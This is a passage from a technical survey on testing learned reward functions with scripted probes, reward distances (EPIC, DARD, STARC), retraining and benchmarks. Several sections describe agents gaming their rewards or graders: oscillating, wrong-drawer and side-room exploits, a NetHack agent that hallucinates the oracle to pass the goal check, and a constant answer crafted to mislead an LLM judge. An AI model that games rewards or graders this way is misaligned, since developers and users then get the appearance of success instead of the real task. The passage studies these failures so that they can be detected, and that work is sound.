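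Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, used real failures without assigning a progress score to every frame. It is hard to say whether a dropped cup leaves a task 20% or 30% complete, but it is clearly less complete than just before the drop. Annotators marked stalls, losses and recoveries, and the model learned from the resulting comparisons. If a robot drops an object and later recovers it, the penalty for an excessive score after the drop is

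$$\ell = \left[\max\left(0,\ p_{\text{drop}} - \min(p_{\text{before}}, p_{\text{recovered}}) + m\right)\right]^2$$

Here $p$ is predicted progress and $m$ is the smallest acceptable gap. Suppose $m$ is 0.10 and the score is 0.60 before the drop, 0.70 after it, and 0.65 after the recovery. The penalty is then 0.04, and it would be zero if the score after the drop were 0.50 or lower. A similar rule for stalls keeps the score close to its earlier value.

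After 30 minutes of training on three real insertion tasks, robots using this reward succeeded 60.0% of the time, compared with 37.8% for robots using Robometer. On three object-moving tasks, the figures were 90.0% and 81.7%. However, Nie and colleagues added the learned reward to a separate task-completion reward using potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The results therefore show that the scores helped with training, but not that a near miss would score below a success if the learned reward were used alone.

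Training on failures doesn't necessarily cover every kind of near miss. VLAC-Cut learned from videos of failures and recoveries and had the highest overall $F_1$ for falls among the robot reward models that used a single camera. Even so, it gave half of the 34 failed runs in RRM-Bench-1K final scores typical of successes. If a reward passes a probe in which the robot drops a cup, the tester still needs to check how it scores the robot putting the cup in the wrong place.

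Another possible fix is to lower the score when an observation looks unfamiliar or the model is uncertain. This might catch a strange collision, but a cup in the wrong basket can look just as familiar as one in the right basket. Tian and colleagues also argue that it is very hard to calibrate how often a model mistakes failure for success if its data contains only successes. The newer Robo-Dopamine targets unfamiliar states, along with the history of the run. In RoboValue, its 8-billion-parameter version ranked successes above failures 86.4% of the time, up from 80.1% for its predecessor. Its recovery result rose from 36.6% to 38.8%, and its result with false instructions stayed at 1.2%.

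## What a pass or a failure establishes

A pass shows that a learned reward ranks a few scripted behaviours in the expected order. Training then searches through everything the agent can do for the behaviour with the highest return. If many bad rewards would rank the probes in the same order, a pass is weak evidence that training will produce good behaviour.

### One inequality for each comparison

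In the Atari audit, a behaviour's return was $w^\top \Phi$, where $w$ holds the reward's 64 weights and $\Phi$ the behaviour's feature totals. With any reward of this kind, the expert outscores the idler if

$$w^\top(\Phi_{\text{expert}} - \Phi_{\text{idler}}) > 0$$

This inequality rules out half of the possible weights. Each further comparison can rule out some of the rest.

The corridor of ten steps, with a limit of 100 steps per episode, shows how much can be left. Suppose it has a side room next to cell 5. Going in or out takes one step, and the agent's position still counts as 5 inside. The reward has three features, with these totals for the three probes:

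| Probe | Change in position ÷ 10 | Steps | Entries into the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, episode ends at goal | 1.0 | 10 | 0 |
| Idler | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Oscillator | 0.8 | 100 | 0 |

With weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, the expert outscores the idler if $w_1 > 90w_2$ and outscores the oscillator if $0.2w_1 > 90w_2$. Neither condition contains $w_3$, so $w_3$ could have any value.

Reward B, the change in position, has weights 1, 0 and 0. Changing the last weight to 3 adds a reward of 3 for entering the room. No probe enters the room, so every probe's total stays the same and the new reward passes. But the best policy is now to walk to cell 5 and go in and out of the room until time runs out. This earns 144.5, compared with 1.0 for the expert. Leaving in time to reach the goal would earn only 136.

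Adding probes helps less than one would expect from the number of pairs. If five probes have a strict expected order, the four comparisons between neighbours imply the other six. If the reward is linear in 64 weights on fixed features, the weights could still change in at least 60 independent directions without affecting the gap between any two probes. Some of those changes would make no difference to training, but the probes can't show which. A neural network that also learns its features could change in even more ways without affecting the gaps.

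### When a finite test is enough

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, worked out when a short test can prove that a robot's reward leads to the behaviour a person wants. They call a robot's policy $\pi'$ aligned to within $\varepsilon$ if, from every state $s$,

$$V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi'}_R(s) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $R$ is the person's reward, $V^*_R(s)$ is the best expected return from $s$, and $V^{\pi'}_R(s)$ is the return the robot gets. Alignment is exact if $\varepsilon$ is zero.

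They prove that a finite test can establish exact alignment under two assumptions. The robot must be rational, meaning that it takes only actions that are optimal under its own reward, and both rewards must be weighted sums of the same features. The tester goes through every state and compares each action $a$ that is best under the person's reward with each worse action $b$. The robot's weights $w'$ must satisfy

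$$w'^\top\left(\Phi^{(s,a)} - \Phi^{(s,b)}\right) > 0$$

where $\Phi^{(s,a)}$ is the expected discounted feature total from taking $a$ and then following the person's best policy. If every inequality holds, any policy that is optimal for the robot is also optimal for the person. The strict inequality excludes a reward of zero everywhere.

In the corridor, one inequality compares walking on from cell 5 with entering the room first. The detour delays the remaining progress by two steps. Leaving out the constant per step, and with a discount factor of 0.99, the condition is approximately

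$$0.0098\,w_1 - w_3 > 0$$

Reward B satisfies the condition, but the version that gives 3 for entering the room does not. The method detects this fault without anyone having to suspect the room beforehand, because it covers every action in every state.

Many of the inequalities are usually redundant. In a small grid task where an agent had to reach a green cell and avoid blue ones, Brown and colleagues could check any rational robot with only two comparisons of trajectories. But finding those two comparisons requires knowing the person's reward and having a complete description of the environment, and a developer who had both would have little need for a learned reward.

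An approximate version of the test, for people who cannot write down their reward, collects a person's preferences between trajectories and checks whether the robot ranks them the same way. In a driving simulator with an artificial person, the best tests judged every candidate reward correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 preferences collected. A pilot study with real people's preferences produced a test that was 72% accurate.

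Watching a policy cannot prove exact alignment without further assumptions, because any finite number of observations leaves some chance of passing a bad policy. For example, a robot that chooses at random between a right and a wrong action has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing correctly ten times in a row.

A further theorem extends the guarantee to all environments with the same states and the same reward, using only two questions. Each question asks for a complete policy in an artificial environment that the tester builds, where the robot must choose in each state between staying put and gambling on reaching the best or the worst state. If the robot answers both questions correctly, its reward is within $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/2$ of the person's in every state, once both rewards are scaled to run from 0 to 1.

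The limit is strict because errors add up over steps. If the reward is wrong by at most $\delta$ at each step, a discounted return is wrong by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The computed return can be too low by that much for the best policy and too high by that much for a worse one, so choosing the worse policy can lose up to $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in true return. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.005 per step could lower the true return by 1.

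### Low average error

Developers usually measure a reward model's average error on recorded data, which can be small even if a few errors are large. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), cited by Luo and colleagues, shows that a low error on the data does not guarantee low regret after training. Regret is how far the agent's true return falls short of the best possible.

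Suppose a developer tests the side-room reward on 10,000 recorded steps, only one of which enters the room. The reward is wrong by 3 on that step and correct on the rest, so its average error is 0.0003. An agent trained on this reward ends up at position 5, enters the room on almost every other step, and gets a true return of 0.5, half of what it could have earned. Recording ten times as many steps in the same way would not change the average error, because the data would still contain only one entry per 10,000 steps.

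### Opening the wrong drawer

A reward can also separate successes from failures well on average while missing one important kind of failure. In the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, training on the reward model Robometer raised the success rate from 17.2% to 27.4%, but also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures from 14.1% to 25.0%. The post-training figures are averages over five training runs, each tested on the same 512 random seeds. Training on another reward model, RoboReward-8B, raised the success rate by 5.9 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 11.6.

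Robometer had a high area under the ROC curve (AUROC), 0.850, on the untrained policy's runs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect scoring gives 1. When the only failures included were runs that opened the wrong drawer, Robometer's AUROC was 0.539, little better than chance.

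The overall figure is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-\lambda) A_{\text{other}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of failures that opened the wrong drawer. There were 72 of these among 424 failures, so $\lambda$ is about 0.17. Robometer got 0.914 against the other failures, most of which made little progress, and $0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914$ is about 0.85.

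A near-miss probe might have passed too. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, so a tester who scripted one of each could well have seen the expected order. The warning sign is how narrow that gap is compared with the gap between successes and the other failures, which averaged about 0.18. If the scores are rescaled so that those other failures are at 0 and successes are at 1, opening the wrong drawer gets about 0.93.

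The fault carried over to a real robot. Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a robot arm without further training, with 120 trials for each condition:

| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained policies differ by 14.2 points in wrong-drawer failures, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 25.0. Their difference in success is too small to distinguish from chance.

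### Which outcomes become more common

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard model of fine-tuning. Training raises the expected reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the initial policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi_0)$$

The KL divergence measures how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the old one's, and a smaller $\beta$ allows larger changes. The best policy under this objective gives each trajectory $\tau$ a probability

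$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for $r$ and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi_\beta)$$

The first term is fixed, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only if $\pi = \pi_\beta$.

As training begins to take effect, an outcome therefore becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all the runs it competes with. Most of the initial policy's runs were poor, so a wrong-drawer failure could become more common even if it scored lower than a success.

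For example, suppose successes score 0.65, wrong-drawer failures 0.60 and other failures 0.15. The table gives the share of each outcome before training and for three values of $\beta$.

| Outcome | Before | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20.0% | 34.8% | 67.7% | 94.2% |
| Wrong drawer | 15.0% | 23.6% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Other failure | 65.0% | 41.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

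The average score before training is about 0.32, so successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more common at first. Wrong-drawer failures become rare only when the optimisation is strong enough for the 0.05 gap to matter.

If the two scores are swapped, so that opening the wrong drawer scores 0.65 and success 0.60, the success rate still rises to 31.7% and then 44.0%. At $\beta = 0.02$ it falls to 9.9%, and 90.1% of runs open the wrong drawer. A developer who stopped at $\beta = 0.1$ would see the success rate more than double, even though the reward scores opening the wrong drawer higher than success.

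### Testing the rule and repairing the reward

The rule can be tested before training. Luo and colleagues did so on a task where a robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy tended to choose a cube by its position, so the main alternative to stacking the decoy was stacking the right cube. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one position. They therefore predicted that training would increase decoy stacks in only one of three arrangements, the one with a similar-looking decoy always in that position. In that arrangement, decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% of runs. In the other two, they fell from 18% to zero.

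The rule gave the right answer in nine studies, and the researchers made seven of the predictions before training. However, the studies cover only two tasks, and the rule describes the start of training better than the end. Somebody also has to label the initial policy's runs, which numbered between 120 and 512 per study, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

A tester with a near-miss probe can use the same comparison. Besides checking that the near miss scores below a success, the tester should check whether it scores above the average run of the policy about to be trained. If it does, training may make the near miss more common even though the reward ranks the probes correctly.

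Training more gently would not have solved the drawer problem, because wrong-drawer failures had already increased at the earliest checkpoints. Changing the instruction to name the upper drawer at scoring time didn't help either. Robometer still gave higher scores to runs that opened the middle drawer. Its scores depended on the type of task, since every average fell below 0.02 when the instruction asked for a cup instead, but not on which drawer the instruction named.

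The researchers instead changed the images. After each simulated run, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back where it started, rendered the frames again, and had Robometer score them. In the new frames, a robot that had opened the upper drawer stood in front of a drawer that hadn't moved. The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the average for successes stayed at 0.61.

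Training on the re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as training on the simulator's completion signal. On the real robot, these policies succeeded in 18.3% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 10.8%. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. Re-rendering the frames without moving anything back did not fix the problem.

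A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than a millimetre, made the drawer policy worse. The initial policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, and training with this rule cut successes to 25.

Re-rendering needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore each object. It also hides side effects, so a robot that opens both drawers gets the same reward as one that opens only the right drawer. It could give the wrong score if the robot has to move an unnamed obstacle first.

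### A hack that nobody would have scripted

Some hacks are much harder to imagine than an obvious near miss like opening the wrong drawer. *Motif* (2023) describes an agent that learned to play NetHack, a dungeon game with hundreds of kinds of monster. Its learned reward came from a language model's preferences between descriptions of game events. In one task, the agent also received the environment's own reward for finding a character called the oracle, who lives several levels down.

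The agent succeeded about 30% of the time but almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which made it hallucinate. Monsters then appeared as other characters. The agent approached one without attacking and waited for it to look like the oracle, and the environment then marked the task complete.

The agent exploited the environment's goal check, not an error in the learned reward. But agents trained only on the environment's reward did not find the trick. The learned reward had taught the agent to survive long enough to use it. The paper calls this "misalignment by composition", because neither reward produced the behaviour alone. Testing only the learned reward would have given no reason to reject it. A tester should therefore probe the full reward used in training, including any parts written by hand.

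Even then, the tester would have had to think of the mold. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the success rate as 40% and reports that earlier algorithms had not uncovered the hack. When the researchers reworded the language model's prompt without changing its meaning much, the agent instead went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. The same probes could therefore miss a hack that appears with one version of a learned reward but not another.

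### When a failed probe is harmless

A failed comparison proves that the reward does not match the expected order. If the order is right, the reward has a fault, but the fault may not affect training.

The two behaviours may both score far below anything the agent normally does. Suppose the reward in the drawer example gives 0.14 to standing still and 0.16 to knocking over a cup. The order is wrong, but both scores are well below the agent's average of 0.32, so by Luo and colleagues' rule, training should make both behaviours less common. The fault could still matter if a later task starts from a weaker policy, whose average might be lower than 0.14.

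A failure is also harmless if the agent can never perform the behaviour. If the door to the corridor's side room is locked, the reward of 3 for entering changes nothing. Similarly, the reward for Michaud and colleagues' grid agent was wrong when no goal was visible, but nothing in the grid could remove the goals. In both cases the environment prevents the harm, and that protection is lost if somebody reuses the reward elsewhere.

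In the fine-tuning model, a behaviour can become more likely unless its initial probability is zero. Suppose a hack starts with odds of one in a million and scores 0.5 more than everything else. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds become about one in 6,700. With $\beta = 0.02$, the policy produces the hack almost every time. As Luo and colleagues point out, fine-tuning a whole network can also create behaviour that the initial policy never produced. The tester should call a behaviour unreachable only if the environment rules it out.

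Finally, the ranking of the probes' total rewards may change when the tester applies the discount factor that training will use. Without discounting, the idler beats an expert whose episode ends at the goal under the corridor's reward C, which includes 0.05 per step. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the idler earns 0.99 and the expert 1.20, so this failure disappears. But the oscillator earns 1.70 with the same discount and still beats the expert. The tester should recalculate the totals for every probe before dismissing a failure because of discounting.

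## How probes compare with other ways of evaluating reward models

A tester who uses probes has to think of each behaviour in advance. Other checks cover situations that nobody chose by hand, but most need something extra, such as the true reward or another training run.

### EPIC

If a simulator has a true reward, developers can measure how far the learned reward is from it using the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance designed by Gleave and colleagues. EPIC ignores changes to a reward that leave the best policy the same, such as doubling it or adding a potential-based shaping term. Subtracting one reward from the other at each step would wrongly count these changes as errors.

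EPIC first puts each reward into a standard form, a step called canonicalization. For an action $a$ that takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$, the canonical reward is

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\bar R(s') - \bar R(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\bar R(S)\right]$$

where $\bar R(s)$ is the average reward for going from $s$ to a randomly chosen state with a random action, and $S$ is itself a random state. Suppose a shaping term raises the potential of $s'$ by 1. The reward for arriving there rises by $\gamma$, but the average reward for leaving falls by 1, and the second term multiplies that fall by $\gamma$, so the two changes cancel. The third term does the same for $s$, and the last one removes any constant.

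EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

The corridor shows how this differs from probing. Reward A is the agent's position divided by 10 at every step, and reward B is the change in position divided by 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, their canonical forms are

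$$C(A) = \frac{x' - m}{10}, \qquad C(B) = \frac{x' - m}{1000}$$

where $x'$ is the new position and $m$ is the average position of the random states. One is 100 times the other, so the correlation is 1 and the distance is zero. Yet when the episode ends at the goal, the oscillator outscores the expert under A but not under B. Both results are correct. EPIC assumes that episodes never end, in which case both rewards favour walking to the goal and staying there. If the developer added the ended episode as an extra state with zero reward, the distance would no longer be zero.

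EPIC also depends on which transitions the sample contains. Gleave and colleagues tested it in a maze where a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They included a deliberately faulty reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near a spot far from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal. The table shows each reward's distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions, and the true return of policies trained on it. Policies trained on the true reward got −5.19.

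| Reward | Random actions | Expert | Mixture of both | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the true reward's values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The distances correctly separate the good learned rewards from the bad one. But with random or expert coverage, Mirage looks like the best of the four, even though policies trained on it did worst. Random agents seldom reach the faulty spot, and experts almost never do. The mixture exposes the fault because it gets round the wall and then strays. A tester who suspected that spot could have found the problem by scripting one visit to it.

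Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret, which is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the true reward and $K$ is larger when the sample covers the optimal policies' transitions poorly. The bound can be very loose. In the corridor, with 11 cells, three actions and a uniform sample, $K$ is 363. If A is the true reward and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the bound falls below 100, the most that any policy could earn, only when the distance is under about 0.0003.

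One of the simpler distances in the same paper is closer to probing because it correlates the two rewards' returns over whole episodes. In a small task where a point moves along a line, this distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.56, while their EPIC distance was less than 0.001. The first figure is high because shaping adds a different amount to the return for each starting position. Probes avoid this problem if they all start in the same state.

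### What DARD and STARC correct

Because EPIC pairs states at random, it asks the learned reward to score impossible transitions, such as a jump from cell 0 of the corridor to cell 10. A network has no training data for these, so its scores may be arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses a model of the environment to choose the next states:

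$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\bar R_T(s') - \bar R_T(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[R(S',A,S'')\right]$$

Here $\bar R_T(s)$ is the average reward for a random action $A$ from $s$, with the next state drawn from the model. The agent could reach $S'$ from $s$, and $S''$ from $s'$. The transitions in the last term may still be impossible, since they go from $S'$ to $S''$, but they are much closer to real transitions than the ones EPIC uses.

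On a simulated arm that reaches for a target, policies trained on one learned reward had an average return of 82.3, compared with 32.8 for policies trained on another. With transitions from random actions, EPIC wrongly placed the better reward slightly further from the true reward, at a distance of 0.182 compared with 0.165. DARD ranked the two correctly, with distances of 0.050 and 0.064. In a second task, where an agent dodges bouncing balls, Wulfe and colleagues trained one reward network on real transitions and another on randomly paired ones. Policies trained on the two rewards did about equally well, but the EPIC distance was 0.690 for the first network and 0.014 for the second. The large distance therefore came mostly from transitions that the agent could never make.

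DARD needs an accurate model of the environment, and its results may not apply if the environment changes. It also works badly when all the transitions available from a state earn nearly the same reward, which happens when time steps are small and the reward is smooth. The differences it compares may then be mostly noise.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, correct a different omission. Suppose the corridor's floor is slippery, and a step to the right succeeds half the time. One reward gives 0.2 for a successful step and 0 for a slip, and another gives 0.1 either way. Every policy has the same expected return under both, but EPIC and DARD can treat them as different. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that average over the possible next states. One version uses the canonical form

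$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\right]$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ under some fixed policy $\pi$, such as acting at random. It then divides each canonical reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the results. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

STARC also has a stronger guarantee. If a learned reward $R_2$ ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then the loss under the true reward $R_1$ satisfies

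$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) d(R_1,R_2)$$

where $J_1$ is the expected true return and $U$ is a constant for the environment. EPIC's bound grows with the size of the true reward, which a large shaping term can inflate without changing what is at stake. STARC's bound is a share of the range between the best and worst policies. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound, so a large distance means that some choice between policies would go badly wrong. Gleave and colleagues had shown that no distance can provide a lower bound for every environment, but STARC is specific to one.

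In 49,152 comparisons of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. Distance estimates are less reliable in larger environments. On a simulated arm, the estimate was about 0.90 for two equivalent rewards, which should have been at distance 0, and 1.71 for exact opposites. These estimates can rank several rewards, but a single estimate means little on its own.

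All three distances need a reference reward. Probes need only a known ranking of behaviours, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient also works from a ranking. Gleave and colleagues suggest two options when no reference reward is available. Developers could train one on a large set of human judgements, but it would be another learned reward that needs probing. Or they could compare several learned rewards with each other and trust the largest group that match. The Atari audit is a reason for caution about this second option, because nearly all the sampled rewards for Seaquest gave idling a high value.

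A distance between reward functions is therefore most useful for comparing reward-learning methods in a simulator with a known reward. It can reveal errors on thousands of transitions that no tester would script.

### Retraining on the frozen reward

Training a new policy on a frozen reward needs no reference, but somebody has to judge the resulting behaviour. It is the most direct test of what the reward does in training, and it may uncover a hack nobody would have imagined.

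Training new policies on a learned reward also takes a lot of compute. McKinney and colleagues varied how much the original policy practised in HalfCheetah. For each amount of practice, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each, which took 50 training runs. More practice for the original policy led to worse new policies, even though the researchers fitted every reward to 2,000 comparisons.

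A second experiment shows how much can depend on places the original policy seldom visits. The environment was a 20-by-20 grid with a narrow gap in a wall across the middle, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inside half. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the comparisons contained little information about the outside half. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original trained alongside the same reward. Averaging barely changed the original policies' performance.

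The single networks sometimes gave high scores to places outside, and averaging reduced those scores. A scripted walk through the outside half would have revealed them without any training. But if the walk had revealed no high scores, the tester would still not know whether an agent could learn from the reward.

EPIC and retraining can give different results. In a smaller grid, the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward began to grow after about 400,000 steps of practice, but new policies trained on the learned reward still did well. The learned reward had become less accurate in ways that didn't matter for that task, though they might matter in another.

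Retraining makes sense once a reward has passed its probes, especially if others will use the reward to train new agents. If the new policy fails, the developers can replay its episodes as probes to find out whether the reward or the training algorithm is at fault.

### Saliency maps and altered inputs

A saliency map shows which parts of an input affect the reward most. The simplest kind shows how much the reward would change for a small change in each pixel, and computing it requires access to the network's gradients. An occlusion map is made by blurring one region at a time and recording the change in the reward. It is better suited to large images, where a single pixel seldom matters.

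In their grid task, Michaud and colleagues used saliency maps to form a hypothesis and altered inputs to test it. The true reward depends on the images before and after each step, because the agent covers the goal when it reaches it and only the first image shows where the goal was. The maps showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the second image. The researchers guessed that it depended on whether any goal was still visible, and they confirmed this with hand-made images containing no goal or several goals.

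They also examined rewards that they had fitted directly to the points scored in two Atari games. The feature with the most consistent effect on the output was the ball's position in Breakout and the score display in Seaquest. The display updates when the reward arrives, so the network could detect a point from the change in digits. Such a reward could still rank idle, oscillating and expert probes correctly, because the display accurately records the points. Brown and colleagues removed this shortcut in their Atari audit by hiding the score.

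A saliency map doesn't show whether a fault would affect training. When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the Seaquest reward became much noisier, but policies trained on it still scored 540, compared with 712 with the display. Policies trained on the true reward also scored lower without the display (934 instead of 1,746), so the learned reward may not explain the whole drop.

Altered inputs are similar to probes, but they usually test a single step, which may be impossible in practice, while a probe adds up the reward over behaviour that the agent can actually perform. Saliency maps are most useful for finding out why a probe failed. They can also help the tester find new probes. If the map highlights the cloth but not the stain, wiping a clean part of the table would be a good probe to try.

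### Preference benchmarks for language models

A reward model for a language model usually gives one score to a complete answer, so there is no cumulative reward curve to plot. The prompt takes the place of the starting state. The most common evaluation is a preference benchmark, which measures how often the reward model scores the better answer above the worse ones.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. Most prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, so random scoring would be right 25% of the time on those. Programs produce some of the labels, for example by checking whether an answer avoids a particular letter. Language models help produce others, so their errors can affect the evaluation of reward models.

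A sixth category, for ties, contains prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. Testers could apply the same rule to probes they expect to tie.

A benchmark of this kind is like a large collection of probes that somebody else has already ranked. It covers far more situations than a tester could script in a week, but public benchmarks are easy to overfit. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the original RewardBench and the new version agreed less for other developers' models than for their own. They see this as a sign that developers may have tuned their models to the older benchmark.

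### How well benchmark scores predict results after training

Malik and colleagues tested how well their benchmark predicts a reward model's performance in two uses. One was best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance at choosing among 16 answers.

Benchmark scores predicted results much less well in reinforcement learning, where the language model changes to earn more reward. The researchers trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models. The reward models with the lowest scores produced worse results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar ones. Some of the highest scorers gave little or no improvement when they were built from a different base model than the language model being trained. Malik and colleagues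 advise developers to apply the recipe for a good reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

Other work points the same way:

- *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between top reward models' scores on the original RewardBench and results after training.
- In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to better results on a chat benchmark. A reward model with 7 billion parameters led to longer and longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with one of 72 billion.
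- *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models with similar scores on three benchmarks. The language model trained with one kept improving, and the one trained with the other collapsed, although the reward rose steadily in both cases.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls this discrepancy the "proxy gap" and reports that its own scores predict results significantly better than other benchmarks do. Independent tests would make that claim more convincing.

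One reason for the gap is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed which errors matter. In the simplest case they consider, a number $z_y$ determines how likely the language model is to give answer $y$, and training changes it at the rate

$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\left(r(y) - \bar r\right)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward. An error on a very rare answer has little effect. Neither, usually, does an error on an answer that still scores below the average, which agrees with the rule that Luo and colleagues tested on robots.

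Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose a model gives a mediocre answer half the time, an excellent one 1% of the time, and answers that get no reward the rest of the time. If the mediocre answer gets a reward of 0.6 and the excellent one gets 1, the average reward is 0.31. Training then reinforces the mediocre answer at a rate of 0.145 and the excellent one at only 0.0069. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, that answer's rate becomes negative and the excellent answer's rate rises to 0.0099.

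A probe can also fail without harming training when a near miss scores no higher than a complete failure. The order is wrong, but the agent may be less likely to settle for the near miss. The analysis assumes a single prompt and exact calculations, unlike real training. Shang and colleagues used it to design measures that weight errors by their likely harm. These measures usually predicted results after training better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes weak.

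### Empty answers and reference solutions

The standard probes have close equivalents for language models. An empty answer, or an agent that takes no action, corresponds to the idle probe, and a reference solution corresponds to the expert probe. Giving the same answer to every prompt tests whether the grader rewards general qualities, such as politeness, regardless of the question. Adding irrelevant sentences to a good answer tests whether the grader prefers length, since the additions shouldn't raise the score.

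How to read the result depends on the grader. Programmed graders, such as unit tests or a check of a database's final contents, usually return pass or fail. The empty answer should fail and the reference solution should pass. Learned graders, such as reward models and language models used as judges, return scores or preferences. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so the tester should compare the empty answer's score with the reference solution's score for the same prompt.

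*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a programmed grader that passed an agent that did nothing on 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. In some tasks, the customer asks for something the airline's rules forbid, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that never replies also leaves the database unchanged, but a good agent would explain the refusal to the customer, and the grader needs to check for that.

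Constant answers can also get high scores from learned graders. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted the same irrelevant text for every prompt on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with a baseline model's. Its length-adjusted win rate was 86.5%. The researchers had designed the text to mislead the judge, so an ordinary constant answer would probably do far worse. A tester should try both ordinary and misleading constant answers, because an agent might discover a misleading one during training.

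Graders can also reject good work. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks graded by unit tests. The audit examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. Because these tasks were chosen for their many failures, the rate among the others may be much lower.

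The tests were too specific to the reference solutions and rejected others that worked equally well. Running the reference solutions would not have revealed this fault, because the benchmark included only tasks whose tests accept them. A tester should therefore collect several correct solutions from people who have not seen the reference or the tests. A tester should likewise use several expert robots, because a reward may score one expert's style correctly and undervalue another's.

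### Comparison of the methods

The table includes null and reference answers separately, although they are themselves probes.

| Method | What it needs | What it measures | What it can miss | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
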